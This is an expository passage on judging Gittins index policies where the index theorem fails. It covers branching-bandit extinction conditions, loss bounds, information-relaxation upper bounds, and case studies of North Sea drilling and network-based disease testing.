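If rewards don't lose value over time and the decision maker eventually pulls every option, every order earns the same total. Undiscounted branching problems therefore usually aim to minimise waiting costs, as in the analysis by Bertsimas and Niño-Mora. The average cost is finite only if the work that each option leads to dies out quickly enough.

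Suppose that each G has some chance of revealing two more G's:

| Chance of two more | Average children | Chance that the G's die out | Expected pulls to clear one G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 1 | infinite |
| 3/4 | 1.5 | 1/3 | infinite |

In the second row, the G's always run out eventually, but the expected wait for a lower-ranked option is still infinite. With β = 0.9, all three cases are unproblematic because the distant future counts for little.

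Maximising the average reward per step doesn't avoid the difficulty, because the long-run average can depend on early luck. In the third row, someone who starts with one G and can fall back on a steady income of 3 has a 2/3 chance of earning 10 per step forever. Otherwise the Gs run out and the average is 3.

With several types, whether the work dies out depends on how the average numbers unlocked multiply over a whole cycle. If each A unlocks three B's and each B unlocks an A with probability 0.2, an A leads to only 0.6 new A's on average, so the work dies out.

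In a queue where jobs leave after one service, a job's children are the jobs that arrive during its service. Their average number is the arrival rate times the average job length, which is the load. Requiring fewer than one child per job on average is therefore equivalent to requiring that the server can keep up with arrivals. The queue then empties repeatedly, with a finite average time between emptyings, so the long-run average does not depend on how the first jobs turned out.

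## Judging an index policy where no theorem covers it

When a problem breaks one of the theorem's conditions, the general guarantees are often missing or too weak to be useful. However, we can still measure how well an index policy does on a particular problem:

1. Solve small versions of the problem exactly and compare the index policy with the optimum.
2. For the full problem, calculate an upper bound on what any policy could earn.
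3. Simulate the index policy and some simple rivals on the same random scenarios.
4. If the best of them falls well short of the bound, find out where the gap comes from.

The best possible policy earns at least as much as the best simulated one and no more than the bound. If the two figures are close, a better policy could earn only a little more.

### Small versions

A small version should keep the feature that breaks the theorem. For joint prerequisites, three options are enough, as in the earlier example where A and B together unlock a prize. Dynamic programming can handle somewhat larger cases. Brown and Smith mention an oil exploration problem with six sites, each undrilled, wet or dry, which gives 3⁶ = 729 situations. Their own problem has 25 sites and about 10¹⁵ situations, far too many to solve exactly.

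Varying the discount factor and the income available from other work can expose a policy that looks optimal at one setting but fails at another, as "permit first" did in the permit and prototype example.

An index policy's loss on a small version of a problem may not be a reliable guide to its loss on the full problem. With several workers, the relative loss shrinks as the queue gets busier, but with correlated boxes it can grow with the number of boxes.

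### What a wrong pull costs

Sometimes the index policy would be optimal, but the decision maker uses a simpler rule or only has rough indices. We can then bound the loss without simulating anything. Imagine following the simpler rule for a while and then switching to the index policy. Switching one pull later changes the total only by the loss from that one pull, so the rule's whole loss is

E[Σ βᵗ · (loss from the pull that starts at time t)].

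Whittle's formula for the loss from pulling the wrong option first gives a limit on each term. If the decision maker pulls an option with index G when the highest available index is G*, the loss is at most

(G* − G) · D,

where both indices are on the income scale and D is the expected discounted duration of the pulled option's long pull, which includes any descendants that rank above it.

Suppose one P and two S's are available in the prospecting example. Ranking by immediate reward puts both S's before P. Each S has an index of 3, compared with 4.07 for P, and lasts one step, so the loss is at most 1.07 + 0.9 × 1.07 = 2.03. The true loss is 0.38, out of a possible 12.19. The bound is too high because it is calculated as if each wrong pull postponed everything else indefinitely, but P is only two steps late.

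As the linear programming prices showed earlier, choosing the wrong option in a near-tie loses little reward. Edwards (2019), in *Practical Calculation of Gittins Indices for Multi-armed Bandits*, adds that near-ties are rare. Edwards credits Glazebrook with a 1982 bound on lost reward in terms of Gittins indices. Glazebrook (1990), in *Procedures for the evaluation of strategies for resource allocation in a stochastic environment*, reported more effective methods. *On the evaluation of strategies for branching bandit processes* (1991), by Fay, Glazebrook and Boys, extended these methods to jobs with prerequisites and to jobs that arrive during the work. It found, in theory and in numerical tests, that "quasi-myopic" rules, which look little further than the next reward, often perform well.

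Similar bounds exist for some problems the theorem doesn't cover. *Index-based policies for discounted multi-armed bandits on parallel machines* (Glazebrook and Wilkinson, 2000) studies several workers who share a set of ordinary options. Most of the paper's policies assign each option to one worker at the start, and each worker then handles their options optimally. If the assignment takes proper account of the indices, the loss shrinks at least in proportion to the discount rate as that rate approaches zero.

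### Extra information at a price

Another way to get an upper bound is to solve the problem for a decision maker who knows more than the real one. This decision maker can ignore the extra information, so their best expected reward is at least as high. The problem is often much easier to solve with the extra information, but the bound may be far too high.

The two neighbouring drilling sites from earlier are equally likely to both pay 4 or both pay −6. With β = 0.9, the best policy earns 0.8 on average. Someone who knew beforehand whether the sites were good would drill both if they were and neither if they weren't, earning ½ × (4 + 3.6) = 3.8 on average.

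We can lower the bound by charging for the information. Let zₜ be the charge at step t, which can be negative. The bound becomes

E[max over all plans of Σ βᵗ(rₜ − zₜ)],

where the informed decision maker chooses the best plan separately for each scenario. This is valid as long as the charges average zero for anyone who ignores the extra information. The best ordinary policy then still earns its usual amount on average, and the informed decision maker does at least as well.

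A suitable charge is the amount by which a pull turns out better than the real decision maker would have expected:

zₜ = (rₜ + βF̂ₜ₊₁) − E[rₜ + βF̂ₜ₊₁].

Here F̂ₜ₊₁ is an estimate of how much the situation after the pull is worth, and the expectation uses only what the real decision maker would know at step t. For the two sites, the charges have this effect:

| Charge | Earned if the sites are good | Earned if they are bad | Bound |
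|---|---|---|---|
| none | 7.6 | 0 | 3.8 |
| with F̂ set to 0 | 2.6 | 0 | 1.3 |
| with the correct F̂ | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

In the second row, drilling the first site carries a charge of 5 if the site is good and a refund of 5 if it is bad. In the last row, the charge and refund rise to 6.8, because a good result also makes the other site worth drilling. The informed decision maker then gains nothing from knowing the answer, so the bound is exact. In practice, the correct F̂ is unknown whenever a bound is needed, but even a rough estimate can remove most of the excess.

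### Drilling in the North Sea

Brown and Smith used free information, but limited how much they used in each part of the problem. They studied an oil and gas field off the coast of Norway with 25 possible drilling sites and one rig. Each well takes a few months to drill and shows whether the site holds oil, gas or nothing. The discount factor is 0.98 per well.

The sites are correlated because they share sources. In the geological model, oil and gas form in four areas called kitchens and may then migrate to 13 underground structures called prospects. A site can hold oil or gas only if its prospect does. In one version of the model, every kitchen is known to have produced gas. In the other, each kitchen has a 40% chance of having produced gas, a 40% chance of having produced oil and a 20% chance of having produced nothing, so there is more to learn from each well.

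Drilling one site changes the odds at others that are already available, so the index theorem doesn't apply. Brown and Smith group the sites into clusters and treat each cluster as one large option, independent of the others. Within a cluster, they fix the drilling plan that would be best if the cluster were the only one. This gives each cluster an index, and the rig goes to the cluster with the highest index. In a simpler version, the results of each well are used to update the odds only within its own cluster, while the other version updates the odds for every cluster.

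For the upper bound, they simulate 400 scenarios for what all 25 sites contain. In each scenario, they assume the decision maker for each cluster knows what the other clusters contain, but not what that cluster contains. Drilling in one cluster then reveals nothing new about another, so the clusters are independent. The integral of the product of the clusters' slopes gives an upper bound for each scenario, and the average of these gives the bound for the whole problem.

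For the version with uncertain kitchens, the results were as follows, in billions of dollars:

| Clusters | Learning within clusters only | Learning across clusters too | Upper bound | Gap | Gap if gas is certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 single sites | 12.3 | 16.9 | 20.9 | 19.0% | 10.0% |
| 13 prospects | 16.3 | 17.4 | 19.6 | 11.4% | 4.5% |
| 6 medium clusters | 17.1 | 17.7 | 18.5 | 4.2% | 1.1% |
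| 4 large clusters | 17.7 | not run | 17.9 | 1.0% | 0.4% |

The gap is the difference between the bound and the best policy simulated with the same clusters, divided by the bound. With large clusters, the index policy is within 1% of the optimum, even though the theorem doesn't cover this case.

Two of these policies are simple alternatives that treat each site as its own cluster. Without learning across sites, the rig drills them in a fixed order of expected value, whatever it finds. With updating, it always drills the site that currently has the highest expected value. Updating the odds raises earnings from 12.3 to 16.9, and then moving from single sites to large clusters adds only 0.8.

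A more sophisticated rival policy, which looked one well ahead and allowed for no learning after that, did no better. With uncertain kitchens, it earned about the same as always drilling the site with the highest expected value. With certain gas, it earned 22.2 compared with 22.7. Because it allowed for only one chance to learn, it started with an informative but unattractive site and put off the profitable ones.

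Most of the original 19% gap came from a loose bound. Between the first and last rows of the table, the best policy improved by 0.8, while the bound fell by 3.0. Someone who saw only the first row might have concluded that the simple updating policy was nearly a fifth below the optimum, when it was at most 5.5% below.

Brown and Smith chose which clusters to merge by calculating how much each cluster's value rose with free information about the others. A large rise meant that the free information was inflating the bound, so they merged that cluster with its closest neighbours in the geological model. They also found two sites that were never worth drilling, and removed them so that they provided no free information for valuing the other clusters.

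We can tighten the bound further because a real driller must choose the first site before learning anything. We force the informed decision maker to start with the same site in every scenario, calculate a bound for each possible first site, and take the highest. For medium clusters, this reduced the gap from 4.2% to 3.0%. It also ruled out every first site whose bound was below what the index policy earned, leaving three of the 25 sites, including the one that all the index policies chose.

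The choice of bound matters too. A common alternative, the Lagrangian bound, relaxes the limit of one pull at a time in the way Whittle did for restless bandits. With N clusters, it is

Σᵢ φᵢ(m) − (N − 1)m,

where φᵢ(m) is the value of cluster i alone with a retirement reward of m, and we choose the m that makes the total smallest. Brown and Smith prove that this bound is never lower than the integral. In the North Sea problem the best choice was m = 0, which amounts to drilling in every cluster at once. With large clusters, this bound left a gap of 5.2% instead of 1.0%.

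Gaps this small are visible only if the simulations are precise. Brown and Smith used the same scenarios for every policy and bound within each version of the model. They also corrected for chance variation by comparing simulated results for a simpler model with its exact values. This reduced the standard errors by a factor of 5 to 100. The bounds for large clusters took more than 30 hours to compute with 400 scenarios, but far fewer would have been enough.

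### Testing for infections in a network

In *Adaptive Frontier Exploration on Graphs with Applications to Network-Based Disease Testing*, Choo and colleagues used the algorithm for trees described earlier to run their index policy and compared it with three other policies. The first picked people from the frontier at random. The second was greedy and picked the person most likely to be infected given all the results so far. The third used a deep Q-network, a neural network trained by trial and error to estimate the long-run value of each test.

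The first tests used random trees of 10, 50 and 100 people, with ten trees for each combination of size and discount factor (0.5, 0.7 or 0.9). With 10 people, the exact optimum could be computed by averaging over all 1,024 possible patterns of infection. The index policy matched it, as the theorem guarantees, so this mainly checked the program. The tests on larger trees used 200 random patterns for each tree.

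The paper reports that the index policy also beat the other policies at every fixed budget of tests, which the theorem doesn't guarantee. It can't have been ahead with a budget of only one or two tests, because all the policies start with the same person and the greedy rule then makes the best possible choice for the second test. But it was ahead when, for example, only half the people could be tested.

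The next experiment added up to ten random links to each tree, with β = 0.9. The program handles loops by keeping a tree of links and ignoring the rest. In the 10-person networks, the index policy was no longer optimal. In the 50-person networks, its lead over the greedy rule and the neural network shrank as the number of extra links grew. One likely reason is that loops can give a person several neighbours who have already been tested. The greedy rule uses all of their results, while the index uses only that of the person's parent in the tree. Brown and Smith's results suggest that recalculating the indices after each test might recover some of the loss.

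The last experiment used real sexual contact networks from an archive of eight studies carried out between 1988 and 2001, and covered gonorrhea, chlamydia, syphilis, HIV and hepatitis. For each disease, Choo and colleagues built three networks of about 300 people from randomly chosen connected groups, and simulated infections with β = 0.99. In one HIV network, the index policy found nearly all the infected people after testing half the population, while the other methods found about 80%. Across all 15 networks, it did better than the other methods or was competitive with them.

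That HIV network had 302 people in 65 separate groups, with 351 links. A tree for each group uses only 302 − 65 = 237 links, so the policy ignored 114, almost a third of the total, compared with 17% in the 50-person networks with ten extra links. We therefore can't predict how well the policy will do from the share of ignored links alone.

No policy can find more than all the cases, so the HIV result is close to an upper bound at that budget. At smaller budgets we know only that the index policy beat three other policies, because the exact optimum could not be computed and the paper gives no upper bound for the real networks.

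The index policy was also faster than its strongest competitors. On one hepatitis network, a single run of the greedy rule took about 28 minutes because it recalculates the odds after every test. The index policy took less than a tenth of a second per run once its indices had been computed. The neural network had to be trained separately for every network.

### What these simulations leave out

Choo and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the infections recorded in the original studies and simulated new infections from it. They gave the index policy and the greedy rule that same model, so the experiment shows which policy performs better when the odds it uses are correct. It does not show how well either would do with odds estimated from other data.

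The odds could easily be wrong. The model for each disease has 510 parameters, some of them redundant, and the full HIV data cover 643 people, 80 of them infected. The model was also fitted to only one observed pattern of infections. The paper's bound on the effect of wrong odds is again too loose to help. With β = 0.99 and errors of one percentage point, it allows a difference of 100 cases, which is more than the data contain. A stronger test would be to fit the model to seven of the studies and then use it to look for the recorded infections in the eighth.

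The simulations also assume that the whole contact network is known before testing begins and doesn't change. In practice, people may forget partners or decline to name them, and testers often learn of contacts only by interviewing those who test positive. An index calculated from an incomplete network undervalues people whose contacts are missing. The paper leaves uncertain and changing networks to future work.

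### Signs that an index is misleading

One warning sign is that a waiting option's index changes when an apparently unrelated option is pulled. With the two drilling sites, each index starts at −1, and drilling one site moves the other's index to 4 or −6. We can check for this by recalculating every index after each simulated pull, using all the results so far, and counting how often the new ranking would change the next decision. In the North Sea problem with certain gas and medium clusters, the policy that learned only within clusters chose a site in another cluster after a dry first well. The dry well had lowered the odds at that site too, and updating them led to drilling elsewhere.

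A policy that never starts is also suspicious. If every index is negative, we should check whether some combination of options would be profitable.

It also helps to add the option of retiring on a steady income and to vary the size of that income. If the best order of work inside a project changes while the project is still worth starting, the Whittle condition fails, but the loss from using an index policy may still be small. In one North Sea cluster, the best first site was a cheap, informative one when the retirement reward was below 9.5 billion dollars. When the reward was between 43 and 66 billion, the best first site was the one with the highest expected value. But when Brown and Smith treated the medium clusters as independent, fixing the plan inside each one reduced the total value by at most 0.19%.

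If a simple rival policy earns clearly more than the index policy on the same scenarios, the index policy isn't optimal for that problem. The first decision on which they differ is a good place to look for the broken condition. If the rival often chooses an option with a much lower index, that option probably has value that its index omits, such as information about its neighbours or an offer about to expire.
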